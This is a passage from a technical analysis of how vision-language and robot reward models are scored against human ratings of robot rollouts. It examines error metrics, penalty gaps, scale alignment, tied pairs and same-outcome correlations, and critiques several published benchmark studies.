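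Rank and distance measures can also favour different models. Wang and colleagues compared their progress model, REMORA, with an earlier one, SARM, on a task of scanning and storing medicine bottles. REMORA had the lower absolute error (0.033 against 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), but SARM had the higher Spearman correlation (0.978 against 0.959).

An average error can hide what happens to a particular flaw. Three more invented models, all with an absolute error of 10, treat the vase quite differently:

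| | A | B | C | D | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Points off for the knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 55 | 40 | 10 | – | – | 40 |
| Strict model | 85 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 40 |
| Lenient model | 95 | 95 | 40 | 10 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| Mixed model | 75 | 75 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The strict model applies the full penalty and gives lower scores throughout. The mixed model applies no penalty, but its signed error is zero because it scores A 20 points too low and B 20 points too high. A signed error near zero therefore does not rule out a missing penalty.

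The choice of reference labels matters as much as the formula. Lee and colleagues use mean absolute error on their scale from 1 to 5, and RoboReward's larger model is off by 0.665 of a level on average. Under their rubric, labels depend only on the final state, so B's correct label is 5, and a model could reach zero error on the benchmark without ever penalising a knock.

Navasardyan and colleagues use a reference score from 0 to 5 that does include harm. A completed task starts at 5, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the share of its milestones that the robot achieved. The score then drops by 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, by up to 1 for retries, and by 1 if the robot could no longer finish the task. Rollout B would get 3 if the vase broke and 4.5 if it didn't.

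The three weakest of the eleven VLMs tested on this scale overestimated the score by 1.14 to 1.35 points on average. Their absolute errors were 1.40 to 1.71 points, so most of the error was upward. This is clear evidence that they inflated scores, at least relative to reference labels that GPT-6.1 Sol drafted and people reviewed for about half of the episodes. It is much weaker evidence that they failed to deduct points for harm, because the same VLMs often mistook incomplete attempts for complete ones. Calling a half-finished task complete adds 3 points to its starting score, while overlooking a bump adds only 0.5. Navasardyan and colleagues could not determine how much each kind of mistake contributed to the inflation.

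Missing scores also complicate the comparison. The system TypeSafe Jev 1.14 had no usable score for 51.3% of the clips, so its absolute error of 0.816 covers less than half of the benchmark. Its share of exactly correct scores was 31.3%, counting missing scores as wrong.

### The penalty gap

The most direct measure compares the two penalties for the same flaw. With H for the average human score, M for the model's score and f for the flaw:

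```
penalty gap for f = [ H(without f) − H(with f) ] − [ M(without f) − M(with f) ]

                  = [ M(with f) − H(with f) ] − [ M(without f) − H(without f) ]
```

For the knock, the first line gives (95 − 55) − (92 − 90) = 38 points. The second line rearranges the same quantity, subtracting the model's error on A (−3) from its error on B (+35). The gap is therefore the extra over-reward that comes with the flaw. Adding 10 points to all of a model's scores changes its signed error but not the gap, which is why the strict model above has a gap of zero.

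*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) uses a related measure for world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. It takes matched pairs of successful and failing action sequences and averages the difference between the values that the model assigns to them. The paper distinguishes a small difference from optimism, since a model can give both sequences similarly low values. Similarly, a reward model that scores both A and B at 30 over-rewards neither rollout but doesn't penalise the knock. However, this measure doesn't use human judgments. A success should presumably score higher than a failure, but human raters need to judge how much a knock should lower the score.

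Measuring the gap requires closely matched rollouts, and noise in the human ratings can distort the result from a single pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of this noise but can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose people take off 5 points for a light bump and 60 for a broken vase, while a model takes off 35 and 30. Both average 32.5 points, so the average gap is zero even though the model gives the broken vase half the penalty that people do. Reporting the gap separately for each level of severity would avoid this problem.

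### Putting both scores on one scale

Signed error and the penalty gap both subtract one kind of score from another, which makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales. Scoring both from 0 to 100 does not guarantee this. A 90 from a progress model may mean the task is 90% complete, while a 90 from a person may mean the robot did it well. If the scales differ, a signed error of +20 could be over-reward or just a difference in units.

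One solution is to divide each penalty by the range between the best and worst rollouts. Human scores for A and D are 85 points apart, so the 40-point penalty for the knock is 40/85 = 0.47 of the range. The model's scores are 47 points apart, so its 2-point penalty is 2/47 = 0.04 of the range. The gap is then 0.43, which is still large. This method assumes that the distance from A to D represents the same difference in quality for people and the model.

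The assumption can fail badly. If a model scored the rollouts 92, 90, 89 and 88, its range would be 4 points and its 2-point penalty would be 0.50 of that range, slightly more than the human share. The gap would disappear only because the model also barely penalised the dropped mug, which would keep its range small.

Another option is to fit a straight line that predicts human scores from model scores. For the original four rollouts, least squares turns the model's scores into roughly 78, 75, 34 and 13. The signed error becomes zero, as it always does when a least-squares line is tested on the data used to fit it, so it can no longer show average over-reward. The penalty gap remains, because the model's penalty is still only about 3 points. The method assumes that one line fits all tasks and kinds of behaviour.

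Matching percentiles goes further and replaces the model's highest score with the highest human score, its second highest with the second highest human score, and so on. The mug rollouts then get 95, 55, 40 and 10, the same as the human scores, so every error becomes zero. This assumes that the order is the only real information in the model's scores. The method can't show whether the model puts too little distance between A and B, which is what we wanted to know, because it takes that distance from the human data.

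Converting marks to coarser levels, as Lee and colleagues did with RoboArena's, also changes penalties. With five equal bins, a fall from 99 to 81 would leave the level unchanged, while a fall from 81 to 79 would lower it by one.

A more informative unit might be the value of finishing the task, measured on rollouts without the flaw. A and C both avoid the vase, and their scores differ by 55 points for people and 32 for the model. In this unit, the penalty for the knock is 40/55 = 0.73 for people but only 2/32 = 0.06 for the model. This choice still assumes that finishing has the same value on both scales, and the ratio becomes unstable if a model gives A and C nearly the same score. But the unit is easy to interpret, and reporting the raw scores beside it would let readers try another.

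### Pairs with equal human scores

Preference-ordering accuracy leaves out pairs with equal human scores, and the effect depends on what the human score covers. RoboArena's progress score gives 100 to both A and B, so the metric skips that pair. The remaining pairs all involve C or D, so a model could rank the collision above the clean success without losing any accuracy. With any score that measures only progress, the rule excludes pairs of successes that differ only in safety or execution, which are the best cases for detecting a missing penalty.

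Navasardyan and colleagues looked at pairs of successful RoboArena rollouts that had equal progress scores but where the evaluator still preferred one. Adding penalties for harm and retries raised their score's agreement with those preferences from 20% to 70%. This suggests that the evaluators' choices were far from random and that these pairs contain useful information, but it does not separate the effects of the two penalties.

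However, some ties do reflect indifference. When evaluators judged two successes equivalent, the score with penalties gave a tie in only 35% of cases, while the score for progress alone did so in 83%. Retries and minor harm caused most of the disagreements. Evaluators apparently often gave these events little weight, so a model that penalised such events could be stricter than people. Dropping ties also hides this error.

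Deutsch and colleagues keep tied pairs and give credit for predicting them:

```
accuracy with ties = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_human + T_model + T_both)
```

C is the number of pairs that people and the model rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. T_human is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, T_model is the number tied only in the model scores, and T_both is the number tied in both. In one published example, the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric gets 14 of 15 pairs right (0.93), and the second gets 9 (0.60). If we drop the six pairs tied in the human scores, the second metric scores higher, with all 9 remaining pairs right compared with 8 for the first.

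Reward models with continuous scores rarely produce exact ties, which would put them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that treats sufficiently close scores as equal.

For the mug rollouts, though, crediting ties in RoboArena's progress scores would make the comparison worse, because a model would get credit for scores that don't reflect the knock. The evaluator's stated preference is the better reference for A and B.

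### Rollouts of different lengths

When a model scores every frame, the scores have to be combined into one number per rollout. Tian and colleagues add them up. Suppose rollout A lasts 60 frames with an average score of 0.50. Rollout B includes a collision that slows the arm, so it lasts 100 frames, with an average score of 0.45. The totals are 30 for A and 45 for B, so the sum ranks the rollout with the collision higher even though its average score is lower.

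In this example, the sum creates an apparent preference for unsafe contact. It can also create an apparent penalty when a robot stops as soon as it breaks something, because the short rollout has a low total even if the damage did not affect the model's scores.

Summing per-frame scores is appropriate if each score is the change in progress since the previous frame, because the changes add up to the total progress and the number of frames has no effect of its own. If each score is instead a level of progress, as in ReWiND's t/T labels, extra frames add reward.

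The average per frame removes the direct effect of length and puts A ahead, 0.50 to 0.45. But it still depends on pace, since a robot that hesitates near the start gets many low scores even if it finishes perfectly. The final frame's score avoids this problem but discards any penalty that the model applied at the collision and later reversed. Researchers could compute all three scores from the same predictions. If the ranking of A and B depends on which one they use, the comparison is not yet good evidence of how the model treats the collision.

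## A direct test: three reward models against RoboArena's evaluators

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with the people who scored RoboArena's robot videos. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model and the people scored the same attempt higher. They concluded that the models "systematically over-reward" unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts. A later survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), cites this conclusion as a finding about real robots. The experiment shows that the models and people often disagree, but it provides much less evidence that they disagree about safety. Except where a source is named, the criticisms below are original analysis, based on the paper's formulas and appendix and on RoboArena's protocol.

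### The rollouts and the models

The test used 723 RoboArena tasks with two to six rollouts each. Within each task, Tian and colleagues ranked the rollouts by the evaluator's score from 0 to 100, and again by the sum of the reward model's per-frame scores. RoboArena also records which policy the evaluator preferred, but only for the two policies in the blind comparison. Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to score the other five policies on the same task afterwards. So in a ranking of three or more rollouts, most pairs can only be compared by their scores.

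The three models were ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine, and none of them ran quite as its developers had used it.

Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment. Zhang and colleagues had also included demonstrations from the scene where the robot would work, but Tian and colleagues mention none. Some of ReWiND's errors may therefore come from unfamiliar scenes rather than a shortage of failures in its training data.

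For GVL, they used GPT-5 because it performed better than the original Gemini model. They also rewrote the prompt, which had covered only task completion, to include explicit instructions to penalise unsafe contact. In the new version, the VLM is a "safety-aware evaluator" that should give a low score if the robot approaches undesired actions and may give a 0 for a clear safety violation.

GPT-5 still received the frames in random order and was told to judge each one independently. This limits how much a brief knock can affect the total. Suppose GVL scores 30 frames at an average of 50, and the knock is visible in two of them. Lowering those two scores from 50 to 0 reduces the total from 1,500 to 1,400, about 7%. Lasting damage could lower the total much more.

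Robo-Dopamine's developers fine-tuned it on one demonstration for new tasks, but Tian and colleagues tested it without this step. The model also needs a picture of the goal, which they took from the end of a successful rollout of each task. They sensibly removed that rollout from the test, but this left one fewer success per task, and successes are usually easy to rank above failures. They do not specify whether they also removed these rollouts when testing ReWiND and GVL. If they kept them, Robo-Dopamine had a harder test.

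### Accuracy by type of task

The models agreed with the human order on about three quarters of pick-and-place pairs, but on tool use they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

| Type of task | Tasks | Accuracy of the three models | Rough 95% margin with one pair per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 0.72 to 0.77 | ±0.04 |
| Reorient an object | 68 | low to mid 0.6s | ±0.11 |
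| Pour | 30 | low to mid 0.6s | ±0.17 |
| Use a tool | 47 | 0.52 to 0.62 | ±0.14 |

The remaining 151 tasks involved pushing or pulling (32), opening or closing (72) and stacking (47). Tian and colleagues ranked all seven categories by complexity and reported that accuracy fell steadily as complexity increased.

They give no confidence intervals or pair counts. The margins in the table are rough estimates that assume one usable pair per task. Many tasks have more than one, so the true margins may be much narrower. But pairs from one task share rollouts and a scene, so they contain less information than the same number of pairs from different tasks.

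Even with these wide margins, the drop from pick-and-place to tool use is probably real. The evidence for a steady decline in between is weaker, because with only 30 pouring tasks, an accuracy in the low 0.6s could reflect the same underlying performance as on pick-and-place.

### The lid and the nuts

The paper's clearest example of unsafe contact comes from outside RoboArena. Tian and colleagues filmed their own robot after instructing it to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The robot lifted the lid and moved it towards the table, but the lid hit the bowl. All three models gave high scores, which kept rising during the collision.

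In a second video, the robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and some landed outside it. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising through the spill.

The lid video is good evidence in one respect, because the instruction prohibits the collision and the user would certainly object to it. The authors also describe the bowl as toppling, which GPT-5 could have seen in later frames even though the frames were shuffled.

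But a rising score does not show that the penalty is zero. If a clean run of the same task ended at 95 and this one ended at 70, the model would have taken off 25 points without its score falling. Tian and colleagues show no clean run for comparison. Spilling the nuts is also partly a failure at the task, because the instruction was to get them onto the plate. A model that misses the spill may be wrong about the outcome rather than too lenient about how the robot did the task.

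Later results give some idea of how common such curves are. In 1,117 videos of real robots, Liang and colleagues labelled the moments when the robot lost progress it had already made, for example by knocking over a shelf it had filled. They ran GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer VLM, and compared the direction of its score with these labels once per second. GVL's score fell in 42% of the intervals where the robot lost progress, and only 17% of the falls in its score coincided with a real loss. The smallest Robo-Dopamine model did about as badly, at 40% and 14%.

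These figures support the broader observation that scores often fail to drop when something goes wrong. They are more relevant to the nuts example than to the lid example, because they cover lost progress, not collisions that leave progress unchanged. Liang and colleagues also looked at attempts that were incomplete or included setbacks. On most of these, nearly two thirds of the evaluators they tested followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A score that mostly tracks time would rise through a collision whether or not the model could recognise one.

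### From disagreement to over-reward

The argument that reward models systematically over-reward unsafe behaviour depends on four premises:

1. The human scores fall when a robot makes unsafe contact or executes a task poorly.
2. The models rank rollouts differently from the human scores, especially on complex tasks.
3. The models do so because they give bad rollouts too much credit.
4. Those rollouts are bad because of unsafe contact, poor execution or shortcuts.

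RoboArena defines its score as progress only, which is a problem for the claim that human scores fall after unsafe contact. The accuracy metric drops pairs with equal scores, so if evaluators followed the definition, the test left out every pair of full successes that differed only in a collision. Evaluators may have taken points off for collisions anyway, but Tian and colleagues do not estimate how often.

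They describe pairwise human comparisons as their ground truth, but their formula uses the scores. This matters most when the comparisons and scores conflict. If an evaluator preferred the rollout with the lower score because the other robot was rough, a model that agreed with that preference would count as wrong.

The models clearly rank many rollouts differently from people. Because the human scores mostly reflect progress, the models may often have misjudged which robot got further. That would be a more basic failure than the one the paper describes.

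It is less clear that complexity made the models worse. Atreya and colleagues found that policies often failed at tasks with tools, sometimes moving only part of the way or freezing. Two such attempts might get 10 and 15 points. The scores are rough, so the difference could be mostly noise, but the metric gives that pair the same weight as a pair scored 0 and 100.

An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly when one robot clearly did better, and 50% when the two did about equally well. If 60% of pick-and-place pairs have a clear winner but only 20% of tool-use pairs do, the model's accuracy is 0.74 on pick-and-place and 0.58 on tool use. These accuracies are close to the reported ones, even though the model is equally good at both kinds of task. Comparing pairs with similar differences in human score would help rule out this explanation,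 as would measuring how often a second person agreed with the evaluator in each category.

Adding up the per-frame scores may also have lowered accuracy, because it can favour longer rollouts. RoboArena stops a rollout when the robot finishes or reaches a time limit, so failures tend to last longer. Sampling the same number of frames from every rollout would remove the problem, but Tian and colleagues do not specify whether they did this, and they mention no other correction for length.

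Accuracy cannot support the claim that bad rollouts got too much credit, because it doesn't show whether a model scored a rollout too high or too low. Suppose people give two rollouts 80 and 40. One model gives them 80 and 90, so it over-rewards the worse rollout by 50 points. Another gives them 30 and 40, so it under-rewards the better rollout by 50 points. Both models rank the pair in the wrong order, so they get the same accuracy.

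Other studies do find over-reward, though it varies between models. Liang and colleagues tested models on failed attempts in which the robot moved as if it were succeeding, or put an object in the wrong place. They counted how many of these failures scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. Half or more did with the reward models TOPReward, VLAC-8B and VLAC-Cut, but few did with Robometer and the general VLM GPT-6.1 Sol.

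However, Robometer can also over-reward failures. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) shows one failed pouring attempt that a person scored 0.4 out of 1. Robometer's score rose to 0.77 only because the cup moved. Results like these support the claim that some models over-reward failures, but they do not show how the models score a robot that succeeds but breaks something on the way.

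The accuracy figures don't show which flaws caused the disagreement. Tian and colleagues divided the rollouts by type of task, and none of the seven categories isolates unsafe contact. They could have used the evaluators' written reasons to find pairs where one robot was penalised for a collision, and reported accuracy for those pairs alone. Without that breakdown, the figures provide almost no evidence about unsafe contact, and the direct support comes from the lid video.

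The claim may still be right. The progress labels used to train ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine include no deduction for a harmless-looking route that damages something, so their scores quite likely lack that penalty too. But this is an inference from their training, and the RoboArena comparison hardly tests it.

### Giving GVL examples of failure

Tian and colleagues attribute over-reward to a shortage of "bad" robot data: failures, clumsy attempts and hazardous behaviour. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt in three steps, without retraining the VLM:

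- For text descriptions, a language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
- They then added images from real rollouts that showed these failures.
- Finally, they added a score for every frame of a bad rollout, to show when and how far the reward should fall.

Text alone made little or no difference. Adding the videos improved accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and on pushing or pulling, where failures were often obvious, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. The videos did not help with tool use. Adding per-frame scores improved accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring.

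In one plotted example, a robot dropped a wiper partway through its task, and GVL's score fell sharply at that point only when the prompt included per-frame scores for a failure. This fits the paper's explanation that a model needs examples of how to score subtle mistakes.

Tian and colleagues do not specify whether the 10% improvement means ten percentage points, which would raise accuracy from 0.57 to 0.67, or a tenth of the original accuracy, which would raise it to about 0.63. With one usable pair per task, a ten-point gain would mean about five more correct pairs for tool use and three for pouring.

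A more serious problem is that the examples may overlap with the test. RoboArena has no human scores for individual frames, so the authors had GVL generate them. For each pair of rollouts that an evaluator had compared, they queried GVL ten times, with a setting that made its answers vary. They kept a set of scores whose totals matched the evaluator's preference, and used the scores for the less preferred rollout as the example of failure.

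Tian and colleagues describe these as test pairs and mention no step to exclude them from the accuracy calculation. If GVL had to score a rollout that already appeared in its prompt with low scores, the prompt contained part of the answer. In a task with only two rollouts, any example from that task must come from the pair under test. Tian and colleagues may have used examples from other tasks or excluded the overlapping pairs, but this is not clear from the paper. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that GVL learned to judge new failures.

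The text descriptions also came from comments on the tasks under test, but they barely helped, which suggests that the overlap in the text did not inflate accuracy much. This is weaker evidence about the per-frame scores, which were selected to match the human preference and could reveal it more directly.

Scores that match the preference can also drop at the wrong moment. If each of the ten answers had an independent 50% chance of ranking the two rollouts correctly, the chance that at least one did so would be 99.9%, even if GVL could not identify what went wrong. The selected scores could then give the worse rollout a lower total but place the drop before or after the actual mistake.

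It is also unclear whether the examples helped because they showed failures or because their per-frame scores showed the VLM how to use the scale. A test with the same number of scored examples of success would separate these explanations, but Tian and colleagues don't report one.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether failure examples help with new rollouts. They gathered examples for five tabletop tasks by guiding the robot arm through mistakes by hand, recording a policy's attempts, filming people making mistakes, and simulating failures. They tested the reward models on 250 rollouts from two other policies, none of them used as examples. They averaged the per-frame scores instead of adding them, so longer rollouts had no built-in advantage.

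GVL barely changed when its prompt included five examples from any of the four sources. This is some evidence against the idea that a few failures in a prompt are enough, but the test did not repeat the most successful condition in the earlier experiment. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older VLM than GPT-5, and gave each example one overall score instead of a score for each frame.

Fine-tuning worked better. Robometer ranked the new rollouts more accurately after training on five examples per task from any of the sources, and the failures that people had guided by hand helped most. This supports the call for more failure data, at least when developers use it for training.

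More data did not always help, however. After training on 20 policy rollouts per task, Robometer did worse than it had without the extra training. The larger sets also meant longer training, so the authors could not tell whether the additional examples or the longer training caused the decline.

These improvements still concern task completion. The human labels ranged from 0 for no real progress to 1 for a completed task. The procedure for simulating failures used seven methods, one of which was a collision, but it kept a run only if the robot then failed the task. Those examples would therefore not include a robot that hit something and still succeeded, so Robometer could not learn from them to score such a success lower than one without a collision.

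### Two objections

Tian and colleagues argue that web data is an imperfect substitute for robot failures with human judgments attached. They accept that VLMs' web training data already includes plenty of accidents, broken objects and unsafe behaviour, which is one objection to collecting more bad robot data. But a VLM that can identify collisions in general may still be unable to predict how much a user would mind a particular one, or to recognise one from a robot's camera.

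The weak effect of text descriptions fits this reply. GPT-5 presumably understood the descriptions but may have been unable to recognise the same failures in the videos.

Newer results suggest that how people query a VLM also matters a great deal. Liang and colleagues measured how well final scores ranked attempts at the same task by how much of it the robot completed. They used Kendall's τ, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GVL, which shuffles the frames, reached 0.27 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same VLM reached 0.60 with the frames in order and a different prompt. Its training data was identical, so a shortage of bad robot data cannot explain the difference. Shuffling may therefore partly explain GVL's low accuracy in the earlier experiment.

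GPT-6.1 Sol did best, at 0.70, compared with 0.57 for the best model built specifically to score robots. General training can therefore be enough to beat specialised reward models at ranking finished attempts. But GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell in only 24% of the intervals where the robot lost progress. This supports Tian and colleagues' view that general training leaves important gaps, though it does not show that training on more robot failures would close them.

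The other objection is that a reward model could output an estimate of its uncertainty. Nobody can safely collect examples of every dangerous failure, especially around people, so a model that detected unfamiliar situations and signalled for help might be more practical. Tian and colleagues reply that calibrating a model's false positives (failures it classifies as successes) is extremely hard using successful examples alone.

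Suppose a developer has 100 successful rollouts and sets a threshold that 95 of them pass. This gives a reasonable estimate of how often the model will reject a success. But the sample contains no failures, so the developer can't tell whether the model would accept 2% of failures or 80%.

The reply is partly convincing. Developers need some failures to check whether a model's uncertainty is reliable, but those failures could be in a small test set, so this does not show that the model needs many of them in training. Uncertainty estimates could also reduce the amount of new data needed by identifying the rollouts that most need a human rating.

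## Separating execution quality from task success

The RoboArena test ranked successful and failed attempts at the same task in a single list. People nearly always prefer a success to a failure, so the scores of a model that detects only success can match their preferences on most pairs. Eight invented rollouts of the mug task show how large this effect can be.

| Outcome | What happened | People | Model |
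|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Clean | 95 | 92 |
| Success | Needed a second try to grasp the mug | 85 | 90 |
| Success | Dropped the mug and picked it up again | 70 | 93 |
| Success | Struck the vase | 55 | 91 |
| Failure | Stopped just short of the shelf | 40 | 7 |
| Failure | Dropped the mug halfway | 25 | 5 |
| Failure | Missed the mug | 15 | 8 |
| Failure | Barely moved | 5 | 6 |

Across all eight rollouts, the model's scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with human judgments, and the model orders 22 of the 28 pairs correctly. Among the four successes, the correlation is 0 and the model orders three of the six pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The same is true among the four failures. The overall figures are high because the model correctly orders all 16 pairs that contain one success and one failure.

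A same-outcome comparison excludes those 16 pairs by computing the statistic only among successes or only among failures. Successes are better for studying execution quality because the robot finished the task in all of them. Two failures can differ in how far the robot got, so a model can often rank them by progress alone.

The credit for detecting success depends on the share of successes, p. Suppose people rank every success above every failure, without ties. A detector that returns only "success" or "failure", and is always right, then has a correlation of about

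```
ρ ≈ √( 3 p (1 − p) )
```

This value is 0.87 when half the rollouts succeed and 0.52 when 90% do. The same model could therefore look much better in one study than another only because the first study's robots failed more often.

Comparisons between attempts with the same outcome need accurate success labels, because a failure mislabelled as a success reintroduces some of the effect of task success. Genua and colleagues recorded 360 demonstrations by human operators and judged them all successful by eye, but 13 failed a check of the objects' final positions.

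### BOT-Scale's 800 rated rollouts

Xue and colleagues compared four scorers with human ratings of 800 rollouts on ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark. The robot succeeded in 505 of the rollouts. Eight people rated a video of each rollout from 1 to 5, and the human score is the average of their ratings.

Three of the scorers were existing models, used as released:

- Robometer, which predicts progress and success.
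- RoboJev, which Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained to estimate the probability that the robot completed the task. It looks at ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others.
- The Success Quality Score from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which grades successes by how steadily a progress score rises. Xue and colleagues took the progress scores from a Robo-Dopamine model.

The fourth, BOTScorer, is their own and subtracts points for flaws it detects in the video. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human score, calculated within each task and then averaged.

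| Scorer | All 800 rollouts | 505 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| RoboJev | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| BOTScorer | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Robometer and RoboJev barely do better than chance among successful rollouts. Each task has 39 to 66 successes, so a scorer with no relationship to the ratings would often average between −0.09 and +0.09. One task had no failures, so its 66 rollouts count in both columns. Without that task, Robometer's drop is slightly larger, from 0.51 to 0.07.

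RoboJev's result is expected because a clean success and a clumsy one should both get a success probability close to 1. This works for counting successes, but it makes the score a poor measure of execution quality. Robometer has a similar limitation because its progress labels end at 1 for every successful demonstration.

The Success Quality Score should do better, because its purpose is to tell successes apart. It combines three measures of the progress curve: how directly progress reaches its peak, how far and how long it falls below its previous best, and how often it stalls. Directness is the square of the highest progress, divided by the curve's total movement up and down. Suppose progress rises from 0 to 0.6, falls to 0.3 when the robot drops the mug, and then rises to 1. The total movement is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.6, so directness is 1²/1.6 ≈ 0.63. A curve that rises from 0 to 1 without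 falling gets 1.

Drops and retries can therefore lower the score. Hitting the vase does not change any of the three measures if the mug keeps moving towards the shelf at the same pace. The correlation of 0.22 probably reflects some sensitivity to drops and retries, though Xue and colleagues do not report it separately for each flaw.

BOTScorer leads, but the comparison of methods is unfair. Xue and colleagues trained its flaw detector on 1,916 labelled video clips from their own dataset, but the other scorers had no such training. Robometer might also improve if it were trained on those labels.

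BOTScorer also receives the true outcome of each rollout, which helps it a great deal when successes and failures are mixed. By the formula above, a perfect success detector that ignores quality would average 0.79 on the nine tasks with failures, and BOTScorer averages only slightly more, at 0.84. Among successes the outcome is always the same, so it cannot explain the 0.59, which is good evidence that visible flaws predict a substantial part of how people rate successes.

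### Two smaller studies

Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar drop for Robometer on real robots. One reviewer ranked 10 to 15 rollouts of each of three tasks, always placing successes above failures. The researchers compared this ranking with two reward models, simple flaw counts and their own quality score, which deducts points for harm and retries.

| Ranking based on | All | Failures | Successes |
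|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Their quality score | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Fewest retries | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Least severe harm | 0.16 | −0.17 | 0.27 |

These figures are very uncertain. If about half the rollouts succeeded, each task had only six or seven successes, and the standard error of an average over three tasks would be about 0.25. The 0.22 for each reward model is then compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The averages also leave out tasks in which a score did not vary, which can make a model look better than it is. The study's results are consistent with those of BOT-Scale but provide little additional evidence for them.

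The retry counts show that mixing successes and failures can also hide sensitivity to quality. Among successes, the reviewer clearly preferred rollouts with fewer retries. Over all rollouts, the correlation was only 0.19, probably because a robot can fail without retrying or succeed after retrying.

Genua and colleagues had 15 people rate 105 simulated rollouts, of which 81 were successes. The correlation for the Success Quality Score fell from 0.50 across all rollouts to 0.25 among successes alone. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a general VLM, it fell from 0.28 to 0.05. The drop is similar to BOT-Scale's, but the figures are not directly comparable with BOT-Scale's averages because Genua and colleagues pooled seven tasks.

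Qwen3-VL received the same task descriptions and quality criteria as the human raters, so a difference in instructions is unlikely to explain its low correlation with their ratings. The length of the gripper's path, a much simpler measure, did better than both. Among successes, shorter paths had a correlation of 0.42 with higher ratings.

The researchers' own measure, SPECTRA, reached 0.81 overall and 0.61 among successes. It compares object positions with those in 30 scripted demonstrations and lowers the score when they deviate too far. It reads exact positions from the simulator, whereas a model watching a video must estimate them. SPECTRA gave a lower score to one success in which the gripper dragged a bin while releasing a ball. The dragging did not slow the task, so a progress curve would not show it.

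### Does a narrower range explain the drop?

Successes usually differ less in quality than a mixture of successes and failures, and a narrower range lowers correlations even if the model is just as accurate. Suppose a model's score is the human score plus a random error. If s_h is the standard deviation of the human scores and s_e that of the errors, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

```
r = s_h / √( s_h² + s_e² )
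```

If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and human scores have a standard deviation of 30, the correlation r between model and human scores is 0.89. If the human scores of successful attempts have a standard deviation of only 10, r among those attempts falls to 0.55, even though the model's errors are no larger.

Correlations with human ratings also drop in other fields when the range of scores is narrow. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) reports that correlations for two measures of speech quality drop significantly within narrow ranges of human ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared only summarisation systems whose automatic scores were close, as they often are in practice. The correlation between ROUGE, a standard metric, and human judgments was then near zero. A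 lower correlation among successful robot attempts therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model ignores execution quality.

For BOT-Scale, the formula gives a rough idea of how much the range could explain. The correlation over all rollouts determines how large each scorer's errors are relative to the spread of human ratings. If the errors stay the same size and the spread among successes is half as large, an assumption made here for illustration, the correlations should be:

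| Scorer | Expected among successes | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoboJev | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| BOTScorer | 0.54 | 0.59 |

On this assumption, the narrower range would explain BOTScorer's whole drop but not the others'. To explain Robometer's result alone, the range would have to shrink to about 12% of its full width. BOTScorer's correlation would then be about 0.15, far below the 0.59 that Xue and colleagues measured on the same videos. The calculation is crude, because the published figures are rank correlations and a scorer's errors may differ between successes and failures. Even so, range alone is unlikely to explain the near-zero results.

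Random differences between raters could also produce low correlations. If people could not agree on which successes were better, no model could predict their ratings. BOTScorer and SPECTRA both predict the ratings of successes fairly well, so raters must agree to some extent. Genua and colleagues also found that the average rating remained reliable among successes, although individual raters agreed less.

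To separate the effect of range from insensitivity to quality more directly, researchers could test only pairs of successes with a large difference in human ratings, such as two points on a five-point scale. An accurate model should order most of these pairs correctly, whereas a model that ignores quality would be right about half the time. Researchers could also widen the range by disturbing a simulated robot during runs that still succeed, which would produce more successes with obvious flaws.

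Another option is to report how much the model's score changes for each point of human rating. In the example with errors of 15 points, the model's score rises by an average of one point per human point, both over all rollouts and among successes alone. Random error makes this figure less precise but does not pull it towards zero. The figure would be near zero among successes for a model that only detects success.

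### R2S-Eval's pairs with the same outcome

VLMs can do better when they compare two videos. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used eight VLMs to choose the better of two rollouts of the same task from the same starting conditions. Each VLM first described each video separately, covering smoothness, continuity, task completion and the visible effects of force. It then chose the better rollout based on these descriptions, with no ties allowed.

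Three people judged 200 pairs from LIBERO by the same criteria, and another 200 from a simulator built to match a real robot. Each set contained 66 pairs of successes, 67 pairs of failures and 67 pairs with one of each. The majority choice served as the human preference.

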